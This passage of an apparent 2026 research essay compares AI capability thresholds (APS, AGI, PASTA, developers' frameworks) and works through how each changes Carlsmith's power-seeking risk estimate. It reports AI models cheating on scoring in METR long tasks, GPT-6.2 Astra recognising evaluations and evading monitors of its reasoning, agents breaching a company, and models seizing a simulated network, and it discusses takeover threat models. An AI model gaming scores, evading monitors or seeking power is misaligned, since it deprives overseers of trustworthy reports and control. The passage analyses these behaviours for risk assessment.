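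| Google, acceleration | Effect | AI research; "substantially" faster | Not required | Not required | One model | Only by early warning |
| Google, automation | Ability | AI research; any team's work | Likely | Not required | One model | Yes |

### Which thresholds imply others

Crossing the APS threshold does not strictly imply crossing any of the others, or vice versa. Carlsmith's preferred reading of human-level AI, in which machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than people, comes closest to implying the APS threshold. That reading implies PASTA, the jobs-and-wages version of transformative AI, and Anthropic's replacement test, since research and most paid work are among the tasks. We should therefore expect it to be one of the last thresholds AI crosses.

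PASTA implies the full automation of AI research, because AI research is part of science. It therefore implies OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. If the machines are cheap enough, it also implies Google's automation level and Anthropic's replacement test. The reverse does not hold, since a company could automate its own AI research while biology still depended on human scientists.

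The thresholds about speed can be ranked from highest to lowest. A company whose models made progress five times as fast would almost certainly also have doubled its pace in Anthropic's sense, despite the different baselines, and Google would presumably count a doubling as "substantially" faster. But a company could reach any of these speeds with tools that only assist people, so reaching them doesn't show that a system can plan or is aware.

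An APS system doesn't have to speed up research at all, as the example of the hacking specialist shows. The APS threshold is most closely related to Google's Stealth and Situational Awareness level, which most APS systems would probably reach.

One model can approach several thresholds within a few months, even though crossing one doesn't logically require crossing another. This is because developers build general models and use the same model for programming, hacking and research assistance.

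### Verdicts on the strongest agents

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the leading agents of September 2026, both had successors by late November. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and said it outperformed Opus 5.5 on almost every capability the company tested. Claude Mythos 5.2, which is for approved organisations, is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, and took first place from Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

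The strongest agents are probably not public. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models that finished training between July and October were responsible for the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. The verdicts below may therefore lag behind the models developers have in-house. Among them, "disputed" covers both open disagreement and inconclusive evidence.

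| Threshold | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| APS | Disputed; probably met on a lenient reading | Strong evidence of planning, good but indirect evidence of capability, little direct evidence of strategic awareness in planning |
| AGI | Disputed | OpenAI's president dates AGI to about now; the best models fall short of an employee's standard |
| Transformative AI | Not met | No change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and AI cannot yet do half of paid work unaided |
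| PASTA | Not met | People still choose the direction of research |
| Anthropic, misaligned systems | Disputed | Heavy reliance and wide access; Anthropic considers strong covert abilities unlikely |
| Anthropic, automated research | Met by the company's overall progress, not by its newest released model | Anthropic's November filing and the Mythos 5.2 system card |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | Met | OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra |
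| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | Not met | OpenAI rates the model High, and the measured speed-up at Anthropic is about twofold |
| OpenAI, autonomy and replication | Disputed | Agents operated alone for days in July; lasting replication is a further step |
| Google, Stealth and Situational Awareness | Disputed | Google cannot rule out that Gemini 4 Argon is close |
| Google, acceleration | Not met at Google; arguably met at Anthropic | Google finds no significant acceleration; METR finds a rough doubling |
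| Google, automation | Not met | People remain involved in research at every leading developer |

The best new evidence on AGI comes from ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch, the research organisation where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which score highest on Epoch's own capabilities index. Epoch is only one employer, and an unusual one, but its tasks test OpenAI's definition of AGI more directly than the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 do. A system that cannot match an employee at Epoch probably doesn't outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

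OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra at High for self-improvement, settling a question that the company's September data left open. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at that level. GPT-6.2 Sol falls below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), although both models are at Critical for cybersecurity.

Applying one company's threshold to another company's models shows how much the verdicts depend on wording. If a doubling of the pace is "substantial", the models behind the acceleration at Anthropic meet Google's acceleration level, while Google's own models do not. The same models would very probably meet OpenAI's High level, because Anthropic's staff report far greater gains than one good assistant would provide. They would still fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold test. GPT-6.2 Astra might meet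 Google's Stealth and Situational Awareness level. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that it showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did and was better in some tests at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Under Google's "cannot rule out" wording, such results count against a model even if it has never escaped control.

Thresholds for autonomy and AI research are less common among other developers. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for autonomy or AI research. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) addressed loss of control, largely by measuring how often its models are dishonest, but had no threshold for AI research. Under those versions, either company could have built a model that reached OpenAI's High level for AI research without its framework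 requiring any response.

### Advanced capability: hacking and research

Hacking is a strong candidate for a task that confers power and at which AI now beats the best humans. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. At $100 an hour, $168 would pay for less than two hours of a human expert's time.

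Human experts spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. That measures the effort that went into the network, not how long a skilled attacker would need to break in, and AISI's results include no score for human attackers. The test was also easier than AISI intended. A setup error started the models further inside the network, though without login details, and no security team was watching for them. Fakti.bg adds that OpenAI's public safeguards against cyber abuse were off.

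Other evidence on hacking also lacks a direct human comparison. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a model OpenAI offers only to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Many people had examined Firefox for years without finding them, which suggests that the model exceeds human experts at finding flaws. But finding flaws is only one part of an attack, and Carlsmith requires a system to come close to automating the whole task.

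The evidence is weaker for research and business strategy. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts may include results that no human had proved, but a proof in pure mathematics rarely confers much power. AI research could confer a great deal, but Anthropic judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 remained well below its human researchers and engineers in that field. It also judged that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. Business strategy depends on the kind of judgement that AI systems lacked in Epoch's tasks and in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues.

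Carlsmith's capability condition requires only one set of tasks, so hacking alone could satisfy it, and probably does. This is uncertain mainly because there is no direct comparison with the best human attackers, and because success in a controlled test may not carry over to a real network with people defending it.

### Agentic planning: what time horizons measure

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of how well AI agents carry out long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes how METR calculates a model's 50 percent horizon. METR first has people with relevant expertise do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that rate is 50 percent.

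A model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours, or two working days. The model itself may finish them in minutes. Companies that need reliable work care more about the 80 percent horizon, which is shorter.

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks on both sides of that length. If a model completes most of the longest tasks in the set, the estimate depends heavily on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve.

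Cheating makes the problem much worse. METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, and over 270 hours (almost seven 40-hour weeks) if it counted them as successes. Neither figure is robust, and the higher one is about 25 times the lower.

For example, suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks. It completes three honestly, gets a passing score on five by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and fails two. Its success rate is 30 percent if the five count as failures and 80 percent if they count as successes. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is then below the length of these tasks under the first count and somewhere above it under the second, where METR has almost no tasks to test it on.

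METR updated its tests on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as improving quickly and getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of these tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach in about 11 months the two-month horizon at which the critique of OpenAI's framework proposed stopping development. However, the human times for the longest new tasks are estimates, and Faisal reports that no model met the standard on work requiring judgement.

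Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He cites internal data showing that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend predicted. His evidence covers only two companies, OpenAI and Google, over a short period. But it agrees with Epoch's results, so METR's horizon is better read as a measure of how agents perform on well-specified tasks than of whether they can do a job.

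This dispute matters a great deal for AGI and PASTA, but hardly at all for Carlsmith's planning condition. He counts a system that plans only to take a single action, so an agent with an 11-hour horizon can qualify as easily as one with a 270-hour horizon. Also, success on long tasks is only indirect evidence of planning, because a model might succeed by trial and error.

Agents' behaviour is better evidence. In AISI's test, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and adapted to unfamiliar problems. They also built their own tools, and AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier tests. The agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated over days. Under Carlsmith's standard, a system plans if its behaviour would be difficult to predict without assuming that it uses a model of its surroundings to pursue an objective. The agents in both cases meet that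 standard.

### Strategic awareness: knowing about power and using it

Current models can give sensible answers to Carlsmith's test questions about computing power and shutdown, but he also requires a system to use that understanding when it makes plans.

Earlier evidence had the same gap. Hadshar cites experiments from 2022 in which larger language models were more likely to express a desire to seek power and avoid shutdown. A model can write that it wants power because people in its training text wrote similar things, even if it has no plan that requires power. In 2023 she found no public example of an AI system actually seeking power because of misaligned goals.

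The evidence from 2026 is about what the systems did, but most of it, including the Hugging Face breach and Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning about the compiler, shows situational awareness. GPT-6.2 Astra's increased awareness of evaluations shows that it can tell something about who is observing it. This evidence is consistent with planners that understand their immediate setting and have no use for lasting control over people or institutions.

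There is a good argument that the condition is met anyway. In a general-purpose agent, the same neural network answers questions about power and chooses the agent's actions. If a user asks the agent for a plan to break a larger rival's hold on a small company's suppliers, the agent will use what it has learned about dependence, contracts and regulators. If it then carries out the plan, it is using a model of power in planning. Strategic awareness also comes in degrees, and Carlsmith requires only that the models be reasonably accurate.

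The argument shows that the knowledge is available for planning, but not that it regularly guides plans. People often fail to apply facts they know when making decisions, and language models may do the same. A model could describe the advantages of more computing power well and still never factor them into its plans while fixing a bug.

Testers could look for the difference by varying how useful power would be to an agent. Suppose they give an agent a week-long task and a chance to obtain administrator rights, which its instructions don't tell it to do. In one version the rights last all week and would make later steps easier, and in another they expire within the hour. An agent that sought the rights only when they would help later would be acting on a prediction about keeping power. An agent that always or never took them would provide much weaker evidence of this. Testers would need to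 repeat the experiment with power over people, such as the authority to approve a colleague's work, before drawing conclusions about anything broader than computer access.

The results would be hard to interpret if the agent suspected a test. OpenAI's findings about GPT-6.2 Astra make this a practical concern, because testers can rely less on its written reasoning to learn why it acted as it did. thezvi goes beyond OpenAI's finding and expects future Astra models to be aware of evaluations all the time. Even if that prediction is wrong, a single model's good behaviour in such an experiment would be weak evidence that it lacked strategic awareness.

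The strongest agents of 2026 are therefore probably APS systems if we read the 2021 definition leniently, which fits Carlsmith's choice of a low bar. They plan, they probably beat the best humans at hacking, and they have the knowledge that strategic awareness requires. A strict reading requires evidence that an understanding of power over people and institutions shapes their plans, and nobody has yet shown that it does.

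### What it means for a weak system to qualify

A system could meet the APS threshold while meeting none of the others. GPT-6.2 Sol may come close. OpenAI rates its hacking ability as Critical but its contribution to AI research as below High, and the case for calling it AGI, PASTA or transformative AI is no stronger than for GPT-6.2 Astra. It is an APS system if it plans with strategic awareness and hacks better than the best humans. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems would not apply if nobody gave the model access to anything sensitive. Google's Stealth and Situational Awareness level would be harder to avoid, because a developer would need good evidence that the model could not undermine human control.

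In 2021, Carlsmith warned that his definition includes some weak systems. Such systems were hypothetical then, but the agents of 2026 are plausible examples. They can take over a simulated network with hardened security when nobody is watching for them, but they do not perform ordinary research tasks as well as a competent employee. Taking and holding power over a society would be a long project against determined opponents, with no clear measure of progress, and current agents are worst at that kind of work.

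This weakness may not last, and weak systems can still do serious damage. For example, the Hugging Face agents breached a company even though they weren't capable of running one. The danger also depends on how many agents a developer runs and what it lets them access, and the APS definition covers neither. Thirty thousand agents with access to an AI company's code could be more dangerous than one much more capable agent on an isolated machine.

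In 2021, someone assigning probabilities to Carlsmith's later premises could picture APS systems as far more capable than anything that existed. If models such as GPT-6.2 Sol qualify as APS systems, the same premises also cover systems that companies sell for $2 per million input tokens and whose work people still need to check.

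## How changing the threshold changes the premises and their probabilities

Carlsmith invites readers to use another milestone if they prefer, but a new milestone affects nearly all of his premises. A stricter threshold lowers the probability of the first premise, because AI is less likely to cross it by 2070. It usually raises the probabilities of the later premises, which are conditional on the first and now describe more capable systems. An estimate that includes both changes, and also counts catastrophes that could happen without AI crossing the new threshold, should give the same total risk as before, because choosing a different milestone changes nothing in the world.

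### A worked example

Carlsmith estimates a 65 percent probability that APS systems will become feasible by 2070 and a total risk of 5.1 percent (5.14 before rounding). Dividing the unrounded risk by 65 percent gives a risk of 7.9 percent if APS systems become feasible by then.

A reader may prefer a stricter threshold, such as an APS system that beats the best humans at nearly every task that confers power. That reader needs two more probabilities. Purely for illustration, this example uses a 45 percent chance that a system crosses the stricter threshold by 2070, and a 2 percent risk if APS systems arrive but none crosses it.

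AI then crosses the APS threshold but not the stricter one in 20 percent of cases (65 minus 45), and these cases contribute 0.4 percentage points to the total risk. The other 4.74 points must come from the 45 percent of cases in which AI crosses the stricter threshold, so the risk in those cases is about 10.5 percent.

| Calculation | Probability of the threshold | Risk if AI crosses it | Total |
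|---|---|---|---|
| APS threshold throughout | 65% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Stricter threshold throughout, plus 0.4 points for weaker APS systems | 45% | 10.5% | 5.1% |
| Mixed: stricter forecast, APS risk | 45% | 7.9% | 3.6% |
| Mixed: APS forecast, stricter risk | 65% | 10.5% | 6.8% |

One mixed total is about a third too low and the other about a third too high. These errors are easy to miss because each number in the totals is a reasonable estimate on its own.

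The size of the errors depends on how dangerous the weaker systems are. If they carried no risk, combining the APS forecast with the risk for the stricter threshold would give 7.4 percent. If they were as dangerous as APS systems in general, that combination would cause no error, but leaving out the weaker systems' risk would understate the total by 1.6 percentage points instead of 0.4.

The later premises become more probable only if the cases that the stricter threshold excludes are safer than average. This is plausible, because in those cases progress has been slow enough that only weak systems exist by 2070. But a commenter on the announcement of a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, argued that AI could kill everyone before anyone saw machines that outperform people at every task. If so, much of the risk lies below the stricter threshold, and a large amount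 must be added back.

The example also assumes that crossing the stricter threshold implies crossing the APS threshold, which is not true of most of the alternatives. Suppose AGI has a 60 percent probability by 2070, but in a quarter of those cases no system plans with strategic awareness. That leaves a 45 percent probability of both AGI and APS systems. If this kind of risk is 10.5 percent in those cases and zero in the other AGI cases, the risk given AGI is 7.9 percent. This happens to equal the risk given APS systems, so the two thresholds could look interchangeable even though they cover different cases.

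### AGI and PASTA in the premises

If the first premise is about whether AGI or PASTA is feasible, it no longer covers how the systems choose their actions. The argument still depends on the systems being planners that understand power, so it needs support for that claim later.

If the threshold is changed to AGI, uncertainty about whether AGI will plan with strategic awareness fits most naturally in the second premise, about incentives. Strong incentives to build AGI are close to certain, but it is harder to predict whether the AGI that people build will plan in this way. Carlsmith's 80 percent for the second premise already covers much of this uncertainty, because his doubt is mainly that modular and specialised systems could do the work instead. A reader who keeps that 80 percent and adds a separate 80 percent for agency therefore counts largely the same doubt twice, which lowers the total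 from 5.1 to 4.1 percent without good reason.

Leaving agency out of the threshold distorts the third premise, about how much harder safe systems are to build than dangerous ones. If the threshold is AGI, a question-answerer with no objectives counts as a safe system, and it might be fairly easy to build, so Carlsmith's 40 percent probability for the premise would have to come down. A reader who keeps the 40 percent is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that every AGI plans toward objectives.

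The effect on the fourth and fifth premises, about large-scale harm and disempowerment, depends on how the new threshold is defined. An AGI with the abilities of a well-educated adult would be less able to disempower humanity than a system that beats the best humans at hacking or military strategy, so the fifth premise should become less probable. Machines that can do roughly any job better than people would be much more dangerous if they sought power.

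PASTA is harder to judge because automated science would also help people contain failures. Both sides would have far better technology, and the result would depend heavily on which systems came first and how much people could trust those systems' work.

### Transformative AI in the premises

Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI already includes some of the outcomes Carlsmith wants to predict, which makes the probabilities hard to keep separate. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 45 percent chance that AI transforms the world with humans in control and a 5 percent chance that AI disempowers humanity. Transformative AI then has a probability of 50 percent, and the risk of disempowerment given transformative AI is 10 percent.

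If new evidence persuades a forecaster that disempowerment is twice as likely as before, and that futures without any transformation are less likely by the same amount, both of the forecaster's estimates have to change. The probability of transformative AI rises from 50 to 55 percent, and the risk given transformative AI rises from 10 to about 18 percent, which gives the correct total of 10 percent. Changing only the risk would give 9 percent, and changing only the probability of transformative AI would give 5.5 percent. People can largely answer Carlsmith's first premise, which is about technology, before they have an opinion about takeover, but they can't do so if transformative AI replaces it.

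Definitions that depend on adoption also settle part of the second and fourth premises, because a transformation would show that people had strong incentives to deploy AI and had deployed it. But it wouldn't show that they had deployed planners. Cotra's definition, which only assumes adoption, leaves incentives open, much as AGI does.

Rapid growth would also change what the fourth premise means. If the economy doubled every three years, $1 trillion of damage would fall from about 1 percent of annual world output to about an eighth of 1 percent in nine years. The fourth premise would become more probable, since AI systems could more easily cause $1 trillion of damage. But doing so would show much less about their ability to disempower everyone, which would make the fifth premise less probable.

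### Developers' thresholds in the premises

Once a developer's model has crossed a threshold, we know that such a model is feasible. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems also requires that the systems be heavily relied on and have extensive access. For that threshold to be met, the company must already have found the systems worth building and started using them, which settles most of the second premise and the part of the fourth about deployment.

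It would be wrong to estimate the risk at Anthropic's threshold by setting Carlsmith's first two premises to 100 percent and leaving the rest unchanged, which raises his total from 5.1 to 9.9 percent. His 40 percent for disempowerment concerns much more capable systems than that threshold requires. His later premises also cover every APS system that anyone deploys by 2070, rather than only one company's current models.

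For an existing model, assessing the third premise is closer to measuring than forecasting. Carlsmith had to estimate how hard it would be to build safe systems of a kind nobody had seen. A developer, by contrast, can test what its own model does, though the model may recognise the tests.

Thresholds for AI research mainly affect how much time there is for warnings and corrections. If progress doubles in speed, ten years' worth have to fit into five, which should raise the probabilities of the third and fifth premises. But crossing these thresholds can also trigger safeguards. OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt, so the risk once OpenAI declares that level could be lower than the risk from an equally capable model whose developer has declared nothing. A forecaster needs to specify whether the condition is the capability or the declaration.

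| New threshold | 1. Feasibility | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. Large-scale harm | 5. Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI or PASTA | No longer covers agency; less probable under demanding definitions | Near certain for AGI itself; agency needs its own argument | Less probable if systems that do not plan count as safe | Depends on ability and on agency | More probable for very capable systems, though defenders gain too |
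| Transformative AI, short definition | Already includes some takeovers | Settled for AI in general, not for planners | Applies only if the systems plan | More probable, since deployment has happened | Partly counted in the first premise |
| Anthropic, misaligned systems | Settled once a system qualifies | Mostly settled | Becomes a question about a known model | Deployment settled, harm still open | Less probable at moderate ability |
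| AI research thresholds | Settled once crossed | Mostly settled for that developer | More probable, with less time for safety work | Depends on safeguards that crossing triggers | More probable if correction cannot keep pace |

The sixth premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, hardly changes under any of these substitutions.

Reading the APS threshold more loosely also substitutes a different threshold. If the strongest agents of 2026 count as APS systems, the first premise is already true, and its probability rises from 65 to 100 percent. The probabilities of the later premises should then fall, because calling a weak agent an APS system doesn't make it more dangerous. Without new evidence, Carlsmith's total should stay at 5.1 percent, though changing only the first probability would raise it to 7.9 percent. Evidence that AI is progressing faster than he expected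 would be a legitimate reason to raise the total.

### The forecasts behind Carlsmith's 65 percent

Carlsmith bases his first premise partly on forecasts for other thresholds. Besides Cotra's estimate for transformative AI, he cites the public forecasting platform Metaculus, where the median date for the first publicly known AGI was 2038 as of April 2021. He also cites a 2017 survey of AI experts. Their median probability that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was more than 30 percent or more than 50 percent, depending on the question. Their median probability for the full automation of labour by the same year was 3 or 10 percent.

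He then gives his 65 percent estimate for APS systems without converting any of these figures. Forecasts for a stricter threshold can still serve as a minimum. If AGI guaranteed that APS systems were feasible, APS systems would be at least as probable as AGI, and probably more so, because the APS threshold requires less ability. But neither AGI nor transformative AI has to involve planning, so they would make it likely but not certain that someone could build an APS system.

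Using the 2017 survey figures directly as the probability of the first premise would produce a wide range of totals. With Carlsmith's probabilities for the later premises unchanged, 3 percent gives a total of 0.2 percent and 50 percent gives about 4 percent. Carlsmith gave the survey little weight because he considered the experts' answers inconsistent.

### How reviewers rated the first premise

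Twelve reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities. For the first premise, eleven of the twelve ratings are clear. They range from 10 to 90 percent, with a median of 65 percent, the same as Carlsmith's figure. The twelfth, from an anonymous reviewer, could mean more than 99 percent or more than 0.99 percent.

| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% | 2% |
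| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 12% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | More than 77% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 2% |

Wallace's answers look like those of someone using a higher threshold. He thought APS systems improbable by 2070, but his figures imply a risk of about 20 percent if they arrive, compared with 2 percent for Aschenbrenner. His answers could also reflect a substantive view about the technology, since he suspected that learning how to build APS systems at all would be closely connected with understanding their goals. The reviewers as a group don't show the pattern that different readings of the threshold would produce, since Soares gave high figures for both probabilities and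 Garfinkel gave fairly low ones.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-one of them, working alone in September 2022, gave the first premise a median probability of 67.5 percent, with answers from 5 to 91.5 percent. They then discussed the questions, and other superforecasters joined in. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives the group's final median, in May 2023, as 80 percent.

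They were also more confident than Carlsmith about incentives (90 percent) and alignment difficulty (58 percent). But they gave only 25 percent to large-scale harm, 5 percent to disempowerment and 40 percent to the premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Their overall estimate was 1 percent.

The superforecasters also gave AGI a 40 percent probability by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. Carlsmith notes that the figures are compatible because the thresholds differ, but leaves open whether the difference justifies such a large gap. Some gap makes sense for at least two reasons. First, an APS system needs to excel at only one set of tasks that confer power. Second, Carlsmith's premise requires only that APS systems be feasible, whereas the AGI forecast was about whether AGI would exist. If AGI would always bring APS systems with it, the superforecasters' figures imply that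 a future with APS systems but no AGI is as likely as a future with AGI.

The forecasters' answers show how much mixing thresholds can distort a risk estimate. They gave a total risk of 1 percent and a probability of 80 percent for the first premise, which implies a risk of 1.25 percent if APS systems become feasible. But they put the risk of an existential catastrophe from loss of control by 2200 at 6 percent if AGI is developed by 2070.

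| Forecast | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems, 80% | Given APS systems, 1.25% | 1.0% |
| AGI, 40% | Given AGI, 6% | 2.4% |
| AGI, 40% | Given APS systems, 1.25% | 0.5% |
| APS systems, 80% | Given AGI, 6% | 4.8% |

The mixed totals differ almost tenfold, partly because the AGI question has a later deadline. That deadline also makes the two consistent totals hard to compare. If the 1 percent and 2.4 percent estimates are both right, at least 1.4 percentage points of risk must come after 2070 or from scenarios outside Carlsmith's premises. The superforecasters may also have been inconsistent, as groups often are when they answer related questions separately.

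### How wording changes the forecast date

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about two milestones that sound almost identical. High-level machine intelligence is reached when AI can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when, for every occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. But in the latest survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of automating all occupations only by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers who ran the survey say they don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition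 and in how they asked probably explain some of it.

The gap has shrunk from 105 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest one, mostly because the forecast date for full automation has become earlier so quickly. But AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and did not publish them until September 2026. Only about 10 percent of the people it invited replied, and it probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may also attract people who are optimistic about AI.

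The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI more exactly, as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent probability that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

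The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is below 50 percent. On the same assumption, they gave a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2065, which is about 60 percent overall (0.8 × 0.75). Their overall probability therefore reaches 50 percent between 2050 and 2065. Using 2050 as the 50 percent date would overstate the probability of the first premise.

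| Milestone | Who forecast it, and when | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| 80% success on software tasks that take experts eight hours | Experts, spring 2026 | 2030 |
| "First general AI system" | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| AGI at the 90th percentile of professionals, if before 2100 | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047 |
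| The same | Experts, spring 2026 | 2050 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

This 70-year range comes partly from differences in wording and partly from different people answering at different times. But the two Metaculus dates come from one platform in the same month, and the two AI Impacts dates come from one survey. Even people who believe AGI is near can disagree by years because they have different systems in mind.

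A much looser definition produces much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Just over 22 percent of the researchers thought AGI already existed, and 66 percent thought it either existed or would arrive within five years. The poll was small, so it is weak evidence about researchers in general, but the answers are unsurprising given such a loose definition.

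Forecasts by a single group can also vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. Their median for AGI by 2070 was 13 percent, with AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or cause an equally profound change. Their median for transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75 percent, with transformative AI defined as causing a year in which world output exceeded its previous record by more than 15 percent. But Cotra's model gave about 35 percent when it used their forecasts for hardware, spending and algorithms. Replacing Carlsmith's first probability with 3.75 or 35 percent, and leaving his later ones unchanged, would give a total of 0.3 or 2.8 percent.

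The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also shows that experts may consider a large transformation more likely than AGI. Asked to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, experts gave an average 35 percent chance to the top two levels. These cover technologies at least as important as agriculture, so they roughly match Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. The experts' answers about AGI imply only a 20 percent chance by 2039. The comparison is rough, because one figure is an average and the other combines two medians. But using the panel's forecast of transformation as a forecast of AGI, or the reverse, could lead to a serious error.

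These forecasts may also be too cautious. The median expert on the panel predicted that the best model would have an 80 percent time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Whether the exact threshold matters

Carlsmith claims that his discussion does not depend heavily on the exact definition of advanced capability, and this is mostly true of his reasoning. The case for power-seeking depends on planning and strategic awareness, so it still holds if the threshold is somewhat higher or lower. The total risk also stays the same if readers adjust every premise. Even the mixed totals in the worked example, 3.6 and 6.8 percent, are well within the range of 1 to 10 percent over which Carlsmith's own estimate varies.

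No choice of capability threshold would reconcile the reviewers' estimates. Thorstad and Kokotajlo differed by only two percentage points on the first premise, but Kokotajlo's overall estimate was about three million times as high. Thorstad gave the third premise a probability of 0.1 percent and doubted that disempowerment would be permanent, while Kokotajlo thought alignment would be difficult and the world's response inadequate.

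Forecasters who used AGI as their condition also gave very different probabilities. In 2022 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38 percent if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' later figure was 6 percent. Samotsvety's question included any catastrophe caused by AI, not only loss of control, but this broader scope is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference by itself.

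The claim would not hold for planning and strategic awareness, and Carlsmith does not extend it to them. At least three of the twelve reviewers wanted more clarity about one or both, and the anonymous reviewer with the ambiguous rating was hesitant about the definition of APS systems as a whole. One superforecaster answered every question twice, using two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged the answers to avoid distorting the group's median. These conditions determine whether the argument applies to a system at all, so changing their meaning can do more than shift a probability slightly.

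Carlsmith's claim is also a poor guide to using forecasts from other sources. The forecasts in the 2017 survey, for example, would change his total by a factor of about 17. Anyone using such a forecast needs to state its threshold, and then either estimate the later premises for that threshold or convert the forecast into one for APS systems.

Forecasters can avoid mixing thresholds by estimating the risk directly. The latest AI Impacts survey asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The average answer was 18.3 percent to the general version of the question and 18.2 percent across all three versions, according to Portfolio, so the wording apparently mattered much less here than it did for dates. These figures cover more kinds of catastrophe than Carlsmith's argument does. The superforecasters' direct estimate of his scenario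 was 1 percent, about five times the product of their median answers to the six premises. However, a direct estimate doesn't show which premise people disagree on, or which one they should try to make false.
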